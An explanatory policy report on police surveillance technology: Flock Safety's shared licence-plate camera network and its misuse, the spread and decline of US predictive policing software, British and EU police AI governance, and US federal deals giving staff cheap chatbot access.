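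Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plan in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026). But he asked how the law would define necessity and proportionality, who would judge whether a particular use is acceptable, and whether the watchdog would have enough money and expertise. The answers should come in the Police Reform Bill, which the government had not yet put before Parliament when he wrote on 17 November.

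## What happened when local licence-plate cameras were joined to a national search?

Britain's police share a database because the Home Office built one for them. The United States has roughly 18,000 law enforcement agencies and no interior ministry that could put them all on one system. Flock Safety, a private company in Atlanta, has linked thousands of them by selling each agency cameras and offering to connect the data they collect.

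A plate reader is a roadside camera that photographs the back of each passing car. Software reads the plate and records the car's make, colour and marks such as dents and bumper stickers, along with the time and place. Flock's chief executive, Langley (2026), writes in *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards* that the company trains its software on plate designs from all 50 states and gives each reading a confidence score.

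The system compares each plate with a list of wanted vehicles. If the number and the state both match, it alerts an officer, who should check the plate by eye before acting. Langley puts errors at fewer than nine per million alerts, but that figure counts only reported errors. The Institute for Justice, which represents the drivers suing over Norfolk's cameras, has documented at least 31 cases in which police stopped innocent drivers. Misreadings caused about a third of these, according to the Reason Foundation's *Automated license plate readers require scrutiny—and due process*, and most of the rest came from human mistakes, such as entering the wrong plate.

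Police can also search the stored records later to find out where a car has been. The national search works on these records.

### A private network of public cameras

Flock's customers own their data, but the company stores it and runs the site where they search. By August 2026, Flock had more than 120,000 cameras in 49 states, scanning over 20 billion vehicles a month, according to *Chairman Hawley Investigates AI-Powered Flock Cameras Amidst Privacy Concerns*, from Senator Hawley's office. Businesses and homeowners' associations own some of the cameras but cannot see police data.

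Shared public infrastructure normally has a public body at its centre, but this network has a company, Flock. For police officers it works in much the same way. Public money, some of it from federal grants, pays for the police cameras, and public bodies supply the records. Flock does the engineering once, so an agency with a few cameras of its own can search thousands of other agencies' cameras at almost no extra cost. Flock can also change a setting for all its customers at once, as the Home Office could with face search.

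The main difference is who answers for those settings. British members of parliament can question a minister about face search, while an American town council can refuse to renew its own contract but has no say over the network. That contract may also allow more data sharing than the council expects. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) obtained police records in Massachusetts and found that Flock's standard agreement let the company disclose an agency's data "for investigative purposes", even if the agency had restricted the data to its own officers. Boston's police had negotiated different terms, according to *Flock Can Share Driver-Surveillance Data Even When Police Departments Opt Out* (Stanley, 2025).

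### What an agency gives and what it gets

By default, only the agency that paid for a camera can search its records. The agency's administrator can then share them with chosen agencies, with every agency within a set distance, or with the whole state. The widest option is National Lookup, which Flock Safety's *Setting the Record Straight* (2025) describes as a tool for crimes that cross long distances and for missing people. It works like this:

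1. The administrator enrols the agency.
2. Every other enrolled agency can now search the records from its cameras.
3. In return, its own officers can search the records of all the other members.
4. An officer enters a complete plate number and a reason, and the search runs across the whole network.
5. Every agency whose cameras the search covered gets an entry in its log, which Flock calls a network audit.

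Flock lets agencies search the network only if they also share their own records. Without that rule, each agency would do best by searching everyone else's cameras and keeping its own private, and there would soon be nothing to search. A town that shares five cameras can search tens of thousands, and as the network grows it can search more without sharing more.

National Lookup also greatly reduces negotiation between agencies. If every pair of 4,000 agencies signed its own sharing agreement, they would need almost eight million agreements, whereas with National Lookup each agency makes one decision.

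The drawbacks of joining fall mostly on drivers, because each new member is another police force that can look up where the town's residents have been. If a force stays out, its detectives notice the reduced access to outside data. The police in Charlottesville, Virginia, closed their system to outsiders after learning that other forces were searching it on behalf of immigration authorities. That also limited their own access to outside data, according to WHRO's *Virginia surveillance network tapped thousands of times for immigration cases* (2025).

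In August 2025 Flock told the office of Ron Wyden, a US senator from Oregon, that 75 per cent of its police customers had enrolled in National Lookup. In a letter to the company, Wyden (2025) wrote that they had probably enrolled because agencies must share in order to search, and because Flock had given an assurance that the Department of Homeland Security, whose agencies enforce immigration law, had no access. In fact, Flock had been running trials with two of the department's agencies, which made about 375 searches between them. Flock later blamed the false assurance on internal miscommunication.

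Three-quarters of customers therefore switched away from the default setting, although experiments suggest that people tend to keep defaults. The gain from joining was apparently large enough to overcome inertia. But some departments may not have thought much about joining. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, quotes an expert describing a police chief who said he had not known that his department had opted in.

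### The Mountain View cameras

Officials in Mountain View, a city in Silicon Valley, thought the city had stayed out of the national search. The council approved a contract with Flock in May 2024. Under the city's policy, other Californian agencies could search its data only with the police department's approval, and state law forbade sharing the data outside California.

Mountain View's first camera went live on 14 August 2024 with a nationwide search setting turned on, which stayed on until November. During those months, federal offices ran searches that covered the camera. The city's *City statement on Flock Safety Automated License Plate Reader System* (2026) lists two offices of the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives, two air force bases, an inspector general's office and Lake Mead National Recreation Area in Nevada. They were not necessarily interested in Mountain View,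 since a nationwide search covers every camera in the network. Nobody can say whether any of them found a car there, because Flock did not keep the records.

A statewide search setting affected far more cameras and lasted until 5 January 2026. The city's police had approved about 75 agencies for access, but more than 250 agencies without approval ran roughly 600,000 searches between December 2024 and December 2025, according to Mountain View Voice's *Amid immigration crackdown, Mountain View discovers unauthorized access to license plate data* (2026).

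The police had audited the system regularly but had mostly checked searches by their own officers. They found the problem during a deeper review. The chief, Mike Canfield, said the newspaper's request for records was part of the reason for that review.

The city says Flock turned on the nationwide setting without the police department's permission or knowledge. Flock disputes this, saying that sharing settings are "always under the control of the agency" (Hassan, 2026, *Mountain View officials allege federal, state agencies accessed Flock camera data*). Neither statement includes a record of who changed the setting, which would settle the matter. Either way, the software was not applying the city's written policy, and nobody at the police department noticed for 17 months.

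According to Flock Safety's *Does Flock Share Data With ICE?*, the company disabled National Lookup for all Californian agencies in March 2025. Until then, its software had offered them an option that state law did not allow them to use. Mountain View police turned off all their licence-plate cameras in February 2026, according to Mountain View Voice's *Mountain View police turn off license plate cameras after data sharing breach* (2026).

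### From car theft to school places

The network audits, which journalists and campaigners have obtained through public records requests, are the best evidence of what officers search for. Bridgewater, Virginia, has 6,600 residents and five cameras. Over the 12 months to June 2025, more than 4,600 agencies from every state searched its data 6.9 million times, according to WHRO's *One sleepy Virginia town. Nearly 7 million hits on its surveillance network* (2025). Mecklenburg County, with ten cameras, had 5.3 million searches.

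These totals are a poor measure of interest in Bridgewater, because one nationwide search appears in the log of every town it covers. That is probably why the place with fewer cameras had more searches. But the volume does make it hard for a town to supervise the use of its data. Bridgewater would have had to review almost 19,000 searches a day. At ten seconds each, that would take six or seven people working full time.

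WHRO checked the two logs for words such as "ICE", "immigration" and "deportee" and found nearly 3,000 searches connected with immigration enforcement. Virginia's police departments had said they would not use the cameras for this, but officers in other states ran roughly nine in ten of the searches. Within Virginia, the Warren County Sheriff's Office ran the most and confirmed that federal immigration authorities had asked it to.

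The 3,000 searches are about 0.04 per cent of Bridgewater's total. The true share is probably higher, because the method finds only searches where the officer typed a word that pointed to immigration. Wyden reported that in a set of 11.4 million nationwide searches, more than 14 per cent gave "investigation" as the only reason and had no case number. If Bridgewater's log were similar, it would contain nearly a million such entries. If one in a hundred of those concerned immigration, the real number would be about four times what WHRO counted.

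The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, analysed millions of searches and found more ordinary examples of function creep. In Georgia, police working for Buford City Schools ran more than 375 searches between January 2025 and March 2026 to check whether pupils lived in the district, according to EFF's *More License Plate Reader Mission Creep* (2026). These made up more than half of all their searches over that period, and three-quarters in the first three months of 2026. Some covered over 5,800 networks. The school district said it was highly sought after and had a continuing problem with residency fraud.

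EFF also found 26 agencies that had run searches because of noise complaints, and several that had run them in connection with job applications. Some entries may be misleading. A police chief in North Carolina said one of his investigators had described a search badly, and that it actually concerned a possible breach of a protective order.

These searches are a tiny part of the total, and some may have been lawful and useful. They also fit the idea that officers search more widely when it takes no extra effort. An officer checking a pupil's address would never ask 5,800 police forces for help, but on Flock's site the officer can search 5,800 networks as easily as one.

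Virginia changed its law in July 2025. Police there may no longer share plate data with federal agencies or other states, may keep it for only 21 days, and must report the purposes of their searches. The same law exempts network audits from public disclosure, so a resident can no longer use a records request to learn who has searched a town's cameras. Reporters nevertheless analysed 200,000 searches from the law's first months, and WHRO (2026) found that officers still often gave broad or vague reasons.

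### Limits on use and limits on scrutiny

Flock has changed its settings several times since 2025. Some changes make searching harder, and others affect how easily outsiders can check what police have searched for.

| Change | Effect on use | Effect on scrutiny |
|---|---|---|
| Federal users removed from national and statewide lookup (August 2025) | Stops direct federal searches of the whole network | Makes federal users easier to identify |
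| Names, plates and free-text reasons removed from network audits (announced late 2025) | None | Greatly reduces it |
| Default retention cut from 30 days to seven (August 2026) | Shortens the history police can search, for new police customers | Little direct effect |
| Case codes and an audit tool made compulsory (by the end of 2026) | May deter some searches and lock out some officers | Increases it inside police departments |

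Flock paused its trials with federal agencies after they became public. In August 2025 the company announced that it would label federal users as such and no longer add them to National Lookup or statewide search (Langley, 2025, *Ensuring Local Compliance*). In March 2026 it offered federal agencies more limited access through three "gates" (Langley, 2026, *Fewer Victims, Stronger Safeguards*). A local agency must first make itself visible to federal users, a setting that is off by default. A federal agency must then ask for access, and the local agency must accept.

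This limits use, because each local agency must now choose to allow federal access. But a local officer can still search on a federal agent's behalf, as happened in Warren County. Local officers have also given federal agents their passwords, according to Wyden. Agencies appear to be replacing the broad settings with individual agreements. Van Pelt's *Public Policy vs. Private Sharing* reports that direct sharing between pairs of agencies has grown as states have restricted wider searches.

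Late in 2025, a Flock executive told customers that network audits would no longer include the officer's name, the plate, the vehicle's description or the free-text reason for the search, according to van Pelt's *Flock Tells Customers to Disable Nationwide Lookup*. Campaigners had been using the audit logs to publish police searches on HaveIBeenFlocked, the website where van Pelt writes. Flock said the change would protect officers and active investigations.

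One entry that van Pelt describes contained a person's name, date of birth, phone number and criminal history, and the system had sent it to more than 3,000 agencies. Van Pelt's solution was to limit the length of the text field, which would stop officers from pasting in whole reports but still leave room for a name and a date of birth. Flock could have kept full entries for the agencies whose cameras were searched and removed personal details only from public copies.

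Under the new format, a town can see that someone searched its cameras, but not which officer searched or for which car. WHRO's count of immigration searches and EFF's count of school checks both relied on the reason field. That field was also how people discovered in 2025 that a Texas sheriff's office had searched nationwide for a woman, giving the reason "had an abortion, search for female". The sheriff said her family feared for her life. Stanley reports that EFF later obtained records showing that the office had opened a death investigation and consulted prosecutors about charging her. Flock says she was a missing person who was found safe, and no one charged her.

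In August 2026 Flock cut its default retention period from 30 days to seven. If a commuter passes a camera twice a day, police would have about 14 records of the car instead of 60. An "Evidence Mode" lets detectives keep particular records longer for an active investigation. The shorter period limits what police can search, although an officer who ran the same plate every week could still build up a longer history.

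The change applies to new police customers, while existing ones keep their current periods, according to Flock Safety's *What Flock's Privacy and Security Updates Mean for Private Sector Customers*. Langley called those periods "democratically approved", but in Bridgewater, WHRO found no mention of the cameras in four years of town meeting minutes. The old default will probably last for years in many towns because nobody there revisits it.

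EFF's *Too Little, Too Late* (2026) called the shorter period the most consequential of the new measures. Towns can still choose a longer one, but Flock has sometimes charged for this, and some towns may not want to pay. EFF mainly objected that a company should not decide how much privacy people have, since nothing prevents it from reversing the change if police move to a competitor.

Flock also required its police customers to adopt two previously optional safeguards by 1 January, according to Fortune's *Flock Safety says it will totally be better* (2026). Officers must enter a case code for each search, except in emergencies, and an audit tool flags unusual behaviour and locks the user out until an administrator reviews it. Langley links reviews by early adopters of the tool to the arrests of several officers. The ACLU's *Despite 'New' Updates, Flock's Creepy Cameras Remain Major Civil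 Liberties Threat* points out that nobody outside the company has tested how much misuse the tool misses, and that officers got past an earlier filter by typing reasons such as "hehehe".

Both safeguards also depend on the police department to investigate itself. In Milwaukee, prosecutors charged an internal affairs detective with running 20 improper searches. He had been assigned to examine a colleague's misuse of the system. Scott Mourtgos and Ian Adams, criminologists and former police officers, cite the case in City Journal and want outside auditors to check plate networks as the FBI checks access to its databases.

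### What police gain

Langley says that in July 2026 police using Flock's cameras detected over 1,000 missing people and over 20,000 stolen cars. Mountain View's police say the cameras helped them investigate burglaries and a reported kidnapping, and they defended the technology while blaming the company. It is unclear from these accounts how many of these successes police would have had without the cameras.

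Some of the published figures are also unreliable. Police in Eugene, Oregon, reported that they recovered stolen cars 30 per cent faster while they had plate readers, according to Right Now Oregon's *Eugene police say license plate readers cut stolen car recovery times* (2025). But the average times they gave were 15.3 hours with the readers and nearly 50 hours the year before, a reduction of about 70 per cent. Flock once claimed that its technology was instrumental in solving 10 per cent of reported crime in the United States. Its own employees did the study behind that claim, and a researcher who oversaw it later questioned their methods, according to 404 Media's *Let's Talk About the Flock Study That Says It Solves Crime*.

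Better evidence comes from a 2026 working paper by Mourtgos and Adams, which compared 216 agencies that installed fixed cameras at different times with agencies that had none. Car theft fell by about 11 per cent in the year after the cameras went live. Other property crime did not fall by a similar amount, which makes a general drop in crime a less likely explanation. Arrests for car theft rose, but the rise began before the cameras arrived, perhaps because departments bought the cameras as part of a wider campaign. Flock supplied the installation dates but did not pay for the research, according to Flock Safety's *Independent Study* (2026).

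The cameras made no detectable difference to the share of stolen cars that police recovered, though police recovered them about six hours sooner. This is hard to reconcile with Flock's figure of 20,000 detections a month. Americans reported more than 650,000 vehicles stolen in 2025, or about 54,000 a month, so Flock's figure would be more than a third of the total. Both findings could be right if police or owners would have found most of those cars without the cameras. The network has also grown since 2023, when the study period ended.

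Earlier trials were less encouraging. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department site that rates crime programmes, classes plate readers as ineffective. But the two strongest trials tested readers on patrol cars more than a decade ago, and one produced more arrests and recoveries.

None of this research measures what the national search adds. Mourtgos and Adams studied what happened in a town after it installed its first camera, and a town can use its own cameras without joining National Lookup. They also did not examine searches for missing people, which police and Flock mention most often when they defend the wider network. Virginia's ban on sharing with other states offers a possible test. If the national search makes much difference, Virginia police should have become slower to find missing people and stolen cars since July 2025, relative to police in similar states that still share.

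## Why did predictive policing spread and then lose ground?

Federal grants helped American police departments adopt crime-prediction software from about 2009. By the end of 2023, its best-known supplier had closed, and Los Angeles and Chicago had both stopped using it. By contrast, British police still search the national database for faces after 13 years, and Flock's camera network has grown even though some towns have left it.

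### Forecasting places and people

Place-based prediction estimates where crime is likely, so that a commander can decide where to send patrols. Person-based prediction estimates who is likely to commit a crime or become a victim of one.

The most widely used place-based software in the United States was PredPol, according to R Street's *What Works in American Policing, Part 6*, a think tank's review of the evidence. It grew out of work by the Los Angeles police and the University of California, Los Angeles, around 2010. PredPol divided a city into squares about 150 metres wide and treated crime rather like earthquakes, where one shock makes others nearby more likely for a while. It estimated the rate of crime in each square as

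μ + Σ θω e^(−ωt)

Here μ is the square's background rate, and the sum adds a term for each earlier crime there, t days ago. θ is the average number of further crimes that one crime sets off, and ω determines how fast the effect fades. As an invented example, suppose μ is 0.01 crimes a day and θ and ω are both 0.1. A burglary today adds 0.01, which doubles the square's risk, and half of that increase is gone after a week. The software ranked the squares and marked the riskiest on a map.

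Another place-based method, risk terrain modelling, uses features such as bus stops, liquor stores and vacant buildings, so it can flag a place before police have recorded any crime there.

Chicago's police built the best-known person-based system, the Strategic Subject List. *Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) describes its first version, which counted people's links to homicide victims. A person arrested with someone who later became a victim had a first-degree link, and anyone arrested with that person had a second-degree link. The estimated risk rose faster with each additional link, reaching thousands of times the general public's risk for some people. The developers did not trust such numbers and capped the score at "500+".

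### How patrols produce their own evidence

Police records contain crimes that residents report and crimes that officers discover. Officers discover crime only where they go, so a forecast that sends them to an area also affects the records used to make the next forecast.

Suppose two neighbourhoods, North and South, have the same amount of crime. Police have patrolled North more in the past, so their records show 60 crimes there and 40 in South. The department has ten patrols a day, and each finds one crime wherever it goes. If it divides the patrols in proportion to the records, six go to North and four to South. After ten days the records show 120 crimes in North and 80 in South, which is still a 60 to 40 split, so the department can't tell from them that the two have equal crime. If it instead sends all ten patrols to the neighbourhood with more recorded crime, the records after ten days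 show 160 crimes in North and 40 in South, and North appears to have four times as much crime.

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, proved a similar result for areas that differ slightly. If an officer finds a crime on 10 per cent of visits to one area and 11 per cent of visits to another, and the department allocates visits in proportion to past discoveries, it will eventually send every patrol to the second area. But this can take a very long time. In their model, if each area starts with 50 recorded crimes and chance variations even out, the second area gets two-thirds of the patrols only after about 100,000 crimes have been recorded there. Ranking areas and visiting only the top ones, as PredPol's users did, distorts the records much sooner.

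Reports from residents weaken the loop, because people call the police whether or not a patrol is nearby. In the same model, the area with less crime should get 48 per cent of the patrols. It gets 46 per cent if reports and discoveries carry equal weight, but 38 per cent if reports carry only a tenth of the weight.

The danger therefore depends on the type of crime. Ensign and colleagues describe an earlier simulation in which PredPol's method, applied to drug crime in Oakland, California, kept sending police back to the same neighbourhoods. Police usually learn of drug offences by looking for them. In Los Angeles, PredPol forecast burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles, which victims often report, so the loop was probably weaker there.

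The software's forecasts still fell unevenly across neighbourhoods. Reporters found more than seven million PredPol predictions on an unsecured server and matched them to census areas. Gizmodo's *Justice Department Admits* says that in most of the cities, the predictions mainly covered Black and Latino neighbourhoods. PredPol called the data erroneous and incomplete. A feedback loop could produce this pattern, but so could differences in how much crime residents suffered or reported.

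### Who paid

The National Institute of Justice, the research arm of the US Justice Department, paid for the first predictive policing conference in 2009 and has since put $10 million into the field, according to a law professor writing in The Conversation. It paid seven police agencies to develop models, then supported trials in Chicago and Shreveport, Louisiana.

The Bureau of Justice Assistance, another part of the department, helped police buy and test the tools. Its grants supported early trials of PredPol and a Los Angeles programme called LASER, which targeted "chronic offenders". EPIC (2022) counted nearly $60 million in grants since 2009 for "smart policing"-type programmes, a category that covers more than prediction.

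Some funding for predictive policing also came from the Edward Byrne grant, which police use for all kinds of equipment. In April 2021, Democratic lawmakers asked the Justice Department which forces had spent federal money on prediction. The department replied in January 2022 that it had no "specific records" of how many Byrne recipients used predictive policing, but it identified at least five cities that did, with grants ranging from $12,805 to $774,808. Gizmodo's list of the cities omits Newark, New Jersey, which the department had named to the technology newsroom The Markup the year before.

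The Justice Department monitored its smaller Smart Policing programme more closely, since police had to compete for those grants and outside researchers evaluated the projects. It knew least about spending under the Byrne grant, its leading source of money for local criminal justice. Cities didn't need federal approval specifically for predictive policing before spending Byrne money on it, so federal officials had no reason to track that spending.

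In January 2024 seven Democratic members of Congress demanded that the Justice Department halt grants for predictive policing until it could ensure that recipients would not discriminate. Their letter, published by Senator Ron Wyden's office (2024), asked for an inventory of every such grant since 2009 and for evidence standards that each product would have to meet. The National Institute of Justice paid for evaluations as well as software in Shreveport and Chicago, so for those cities the professor in The Conversation goes too far in saying that officials paid for these tools without seriously asking whether they worked. But those evaluations came after the police had started using the tools.

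### Four tests of the software

The most favourable result came from a trial in three Los Angeles police divisions between 2011 and 2013, reported in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015). Each day, PredPol's algorithm and a crime analyst separately chose the same number of squares, usually 20 for each 12-hour shift, and a random draw decided whose map officers would get. The two kinds of map looked alike, and officers did not know there were two sources. They spent their spare time in the marked squares.

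Over 510 test days, the algorithm's squares contained 4.2 per cent of the targeted crimes, compared with 2.2 per cent for the analysts' squares. On the algorithm's days, more patrol time in the squares was associated with less crime across the division. The researchers estimated a 7.4 per cent reduction at average patrol levels and found no statistically significant effect on the analysts' days.

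The 7.4 per cent figure is the estimated effect of patrolling the algorithm's squares compared with not patrolling them. The Justice Department's CrimeSolutions site wrongly describes it as a comparison between the algorithm and the analysts. The estimated effect on the analysts' days was about half as large, but both estimates were so uncertain that the difference could easily be chance. Patrol time was also not random. Officers have more spare time when fewer calls come in, so quiet days could combine more patrolling with less crime even if the patrols had no effect.

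Two of the seven researchers had founded PredPol, and three more sat on its advisory board. Their finding that the algorithm located about twice as much crime is more reliable than their estimate of crime prevented, because it comes from a direct count. The algorithm also tended to choose the same squares repeatedly. In one division, 97 per cent of its squares were the same the next day and 62 per cent were the same a month later.

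Shreveport's police built their own model, which estimated the chance of a property crime in the next month in each square about 120 metres wide. In 2012, three districts sent overtime patrols to squares where that chance was at least 40 per cent, while three similar districts sent theirs to places with recent clusters of crime. RAND, a research organisation, found no statistical evidence that crime fell more in the districts using predictions.

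The trial covered only six districts, so it could have missed a moderate benefit. The police also skipped the monthly meetings at which commanders were supposed to agree on tactics, and the hours they spent on the programme fell by more than 60 per cent during the trial. Property crime in two prediction districts under one commander fell by 35 per cent relative to the comparison districts during the first four months, when officers put in the most time. That command also had closer supervision and its own tactics, so the prediction map may have had little to do with the improvement.

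Chicago tested predictions about people, giving police district commanders a list of 426 names in March 2013. Saunders and colleagues compared those people with unlisted people who had similar arrest records and links to homicide victims. Over the next year, people on the list were no less likely to be victims of a shooting or homicide, but they were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. The researchers suspected that some officers had used the list to find suspects for shootings that had already happened.

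The study is weak evidence on whether a well-run prevention programme would have worked, because Chicago hardly had one. Commanders received no practical instructions about what to do with the names. The model also could not have identified most victims. Only 16 per cent of the 405 people killed in the city that year had a link to an earlier homicide victim, so even a perfect ranking of such links would have missed about five in six.

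The last test was a check of records in Plainfield, New Jersey, after PredPol had renamed itself Geolitica. The Markup compared about 23,600 predictions with crimes that people later reported to the police, and fewer than 1 per cent matched. Burglary is rare on any one block during any one shift, and the rate in the Los Angeles trial was also just under 1 per cent, with 81 crimes in the roughly 8,700 squares that the algorithm marked. Plainfield's figure therefore does not show that the software had got worse. But even if the algorithm was twice as good as an analyst, officers would have found nothing on almost every visit to a marked square.

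### Departments let it go

Los Angeles shut down LASER in 2019, and Chicago retired its list the same year. Los Angeles dropped PredPol in 2020, after the police department's inspector general had found too little data to show that it reduced crime. That year Santa Cruz, the Californian city where PredPol started, became the first in the country to ban predictive policing. Geolitica closed in 2023.

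The sheriff's office in Pasco County, Florida, went furthest in acting on predictions about people. It used an algorithm to flag likely offenders, some of them children, and repeatedly sent deputies to their homes, often at night. In 2024 it settled a lawsuit by four residents. According to R Street, it paid them $105,000, admitted violating residents' constitutional rights and agreed never to run such a programme again.

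Prediction outlasted these programmes. SoundThinking, which sells gunshot detectors, took over Geolitica's clients and now offers forecasting as one part of a larger package. An American department can keep using prediction after losing the company that supplied it, much as police in North Rhine-Westphalia are replacing Palantir but keeping automated analysis.

### Why it was easier to drop than a shared database

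Departments may have abandoned predictive policing because its results were weak, because it had little connection to other police work, or because grants ended. Looking at which tools lasted helps to separate these explanations.

| Tool | Evidence of results | What else is tied to it | Source of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| PredPol in Los Angeles | One favourable trial, run partly by its founders | Very little | Federal grants for early tests |
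| Chicago's list | No fall in victimisation | Home visits and some arrests | $3.8 million in federal grants |
| British face search | Accurate in a laboratory, with few figures on solved cases | The national police database | The Home Office |
| Flock's plate cameras | About 11 per cent less car theft in one study | Thousands of other agencies' cameras | Local budgets and some federal grants |

Chicago's police department kept using the scores from its list for three years after an unfavourable evaluation appeared in 2016. By the time of the evaluation, more than 280,000 residents had scores high enough to interest the police. Face search has also remained in use in Britain without good evidence of how many cases it solves.

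Predictive policing may have lost ground less because of the evaluations than because officers gained little new information from it. A prediction map mostly sends patrols to blocks they already consider troublesome, whereas a face search can give a detective a name that nobody at the station knew. Police in Rio Rancho, New Mexico, concluded that they had learned little from the prediction software.

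Predictive policing's lack of connection to other police work explains the cases better. PredPol's software copied crime reports from the police records system and returned a map, which commanders printed for officers at the start of a shift. A department that cancelled it kept all its records. One city's forecasts were no use to another, so cancelling did not cut detectives off from other departments' data, whereas leaving Flock's National Lookup does. In Chicago, more than two-thirds of the command presentations that Saunders and colleagues observed did not mention the list.

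Chicago is also the main problem for this explanation, because its scores later spread to more of the department. Police used them to choose people for home visits and targeted arrests, and the scores appeared in arrest records, according to the Daily Herald. The police still dropped the system, and by then its critics included the city's inspector general, who found the scores unreliable and the officers poorly trained to use them.

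The end of a federal grant helps to explain when Chicago stopped using its programme, but a large city could have replaced the money if its police had valued the tool. The police told the inspector general in August 2019 that they would stop when the grant ran out a month later. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *The Chicago Police Department’s Former Predictive Risk Models* (2020) put the grants at $3.8 million in all. Federal support also continued after both Chicago and Los Angeles had quit, and EPIC counted nearly $4 million in new smart-policing grants in 2021. In Shreveport, effort collapsed while the department still had grant money left, partly because commanders struggled to find officers for the work.

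Federal grants and the lack of connection between departments' systems probably combined to make predictive policing spread and then lose ground. The grants covered each department's startup costs, but they bought separate systems that ran on separate records, so the tools did not become more useful as more departments joined. Once a grant ended, the department had to decide whether the tool was worth paying for, and could easily drop it. Protest alone does not explain why predictive policing fared worse than face search and plate cameras, which campaigners have also fought, but a police chief can more easily give way over a tool that few officers would miss.

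### Prediction in Europe since 2025

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned systems that assess or predict a person's risk of committing a crime solely by profiling them or judging their personality. Police may still use software to support a human assessment that already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime. The ban generally does not cover forecasts of where crime will occur.

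The word "solely" leaves room for argument. Before Chicago's police issued their first list, staff reviewed the computer's ranking and changed some of the names. A European force that did the same might argue that it had not relied solely on profiling, although it would still have to point to facts about a crime.

The Act does not bind British police forces, and several of them use prediction. *Police.AI*, from the security think tank RUSI, lists forecasting demand, managing domestic abuse risk and finding hidden links in intelligence among the uses. It also says the Ministry of Justice reportedly began work on a "Homicide Prevention Project", later renamed "sharing data to improve risk assessment". *Policing and AI*, from the academic network SPRITE+ Hub, lists predicting crime hotspots among the applications under way. *Fighting crime with code* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported in November 2026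 that Bedfordshire Police was using AI and other technology to stop crime, including domestic abuse and child exploitation, before it happens.

These uses differ greatly in their risk to individuals. A forecast of how many emergency calls to expect on a Saturday night carries little risk. A score that marks somebody as a likely abuser could bring police to that person's door, though it might also protect a victim whom officers would otherwise overlook.

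Storer reported in *Who governs police AI?* (May 2026) that each British force largely decided for itself how to buy, test and use AI. The government wants to change this through a national centre called Police.AI. Under the plan announced in January 2026 in Science & Technology in Policing's *New £115m AI centre for policing will help catch more criminals quicker*, the centre would test products and make approved ones available to all 43 forces in England and Wales, with training and support.

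The centre opened in June with £75 million over three years, part of a £140 million programme for AI in policing. Its first-year priorities, set out in the government's *PoliceAI to speed up investigations and fight crime*, are sorting digital evidence, detecting deepfakes and returning stolen tools to their owners. They do not include a crime-prediction product.

If the centre later approves a prediction tool, that tool would have the central supply and official approval that the American grants never provided, but officers might still find its forecasts of little use. RUSI also warns that national police technology has often arrived late. The replacement for Britain's 1970s police computer was almost six years late, and its cost had risen by 68 per cent to £1.1 billion by 2021.

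Approval would also make the centre's tests more important. The government has promised independent checks of accuracy and bias, but a check that compares forecasts with police records can miss a feedback loop, because the patrols helped to produce those records. A better test would compare the forecasts with evidence that patrols do not affect, such as surveys of crime victims. Daragh Murray, a researcher at Queen Mary University London, told Storer that without a unifying legal framework the centre's safeguards amount to self-regulation. Liberty's *Demand Limits on Police AI* calls for a regulator with power to enforce mandatory testing, and for a ban on systems that prove unsafe or discriminatory.

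## What happened when governments gave staff chatbots for almost nothing?

Grants paid for crime-prediction software until the money ran out, and police departments then had to decide whether it was worth paying for themselves. US federal agencies faced a similar decision about chatbots in autumn 2026. For about a year they had been able to get the best-known chatbots for a dollar or less and to try several models on a free government platform. Then GSA and some of the companies began to charge for use.

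### A dollar for how many people?

GSA launched OneGov, its programme of government-wide deals, in April 2025. Its first chatbot deal, announced in August (GSA, 2025), let any federal agency have ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's version for large organizations, for $1 for a year. The earlier contract price was $191 a year for each user. A GSA spokesperson said in the Washington Examiner's *GSA partners with OpenAI to give federal agencies access to ChatGPT* that an agency with 1,000 users would have paid $191,000.

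GSA agreed to the same $1 price with Anthropic for Claude and opened that offer to Congress and the federal courts. Google charged 47 cents for Gemini, xAI charged 42 cents for Grok, and Perplexity charged 25 cents for its AI search service.

GSA has published two versions of the $1 price. Its announcements set the fee at $1 per agency, and the spokesperson said an agency would pay $1 whether it had 1,000 users or 5,000. But by spring 2026, GSA's catalogue for agency buyers, *OneGov IT*, listed ChatGPT at $1 per user. That September, *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month* (Will, 2026) also described the Claude offer as $1 per user.

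The price in August 2025 was almost certainly per agency, because the spokesperson worked through the example. GSA may have changed the terms later or mislabelled the listing. An agency with 5,000 users would have owed $1 if the price was per agency or $5,000 if it was per user, both far less than the $955,000 at the old rate. Google, xAI and Perplexity charged per agency throughout.

GSA opened its free platform, USAi, in the same month as the first dollar deal. Zach Whitman, GSA's chief AI officer, told MeriTalk (2026) that both programmes were meant to overcome "inertia" among agencies that did not want to buy everyone a licence just to try a chatbot. Nobody knew the value of giving every employee a chatbot, he said, so GSA wanted to provide access and collect the data.

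### Three million people with access

In May 2026 Birgit Smeltzer, who directs GSA's Office of IT Products, said agencies had placed more than 120 orders for AI tools under OneGov. FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026) reported that the orders made the tools available to about 3.4 million people. That averages about 28,000 people per order, so a few department-wide orders probably cover most of those people.

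OneGov's 3.4 million must include many of the Pentagon's three million staff, because the other federal departments together employ far fewer than 3.4 million people. Adding the two figures would count many people twice.

None of this shows how many people use the tools. OpenAI says it has over a million government users, but that figure includes state and local governments. USAi had a little over 25 participating agencies by June 2026, but the number of agencies is a poor guide to how many people use it.

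The Pentagon has published the most about use. The table shows how the figures for its chatbot site, GenAI.mil, changed.

| Date | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 80,000 users at launch | Constantin (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* |
| June 2026 | 1.5 million users | Constantin |
| Early September 2026 | 1.7 million users | Quiroz-Gutierrez |
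| Late September 2026 | More than 2 million users in one week | Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* |
| Late September 2026 | About half a million "power users" | Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’* |

Two million people, two-thirds of the workforce, used the site in one week, a large share for a site less than a year old. But only about half a million counted as power users, or one in six of the staff and less than a quarter of that week's users.

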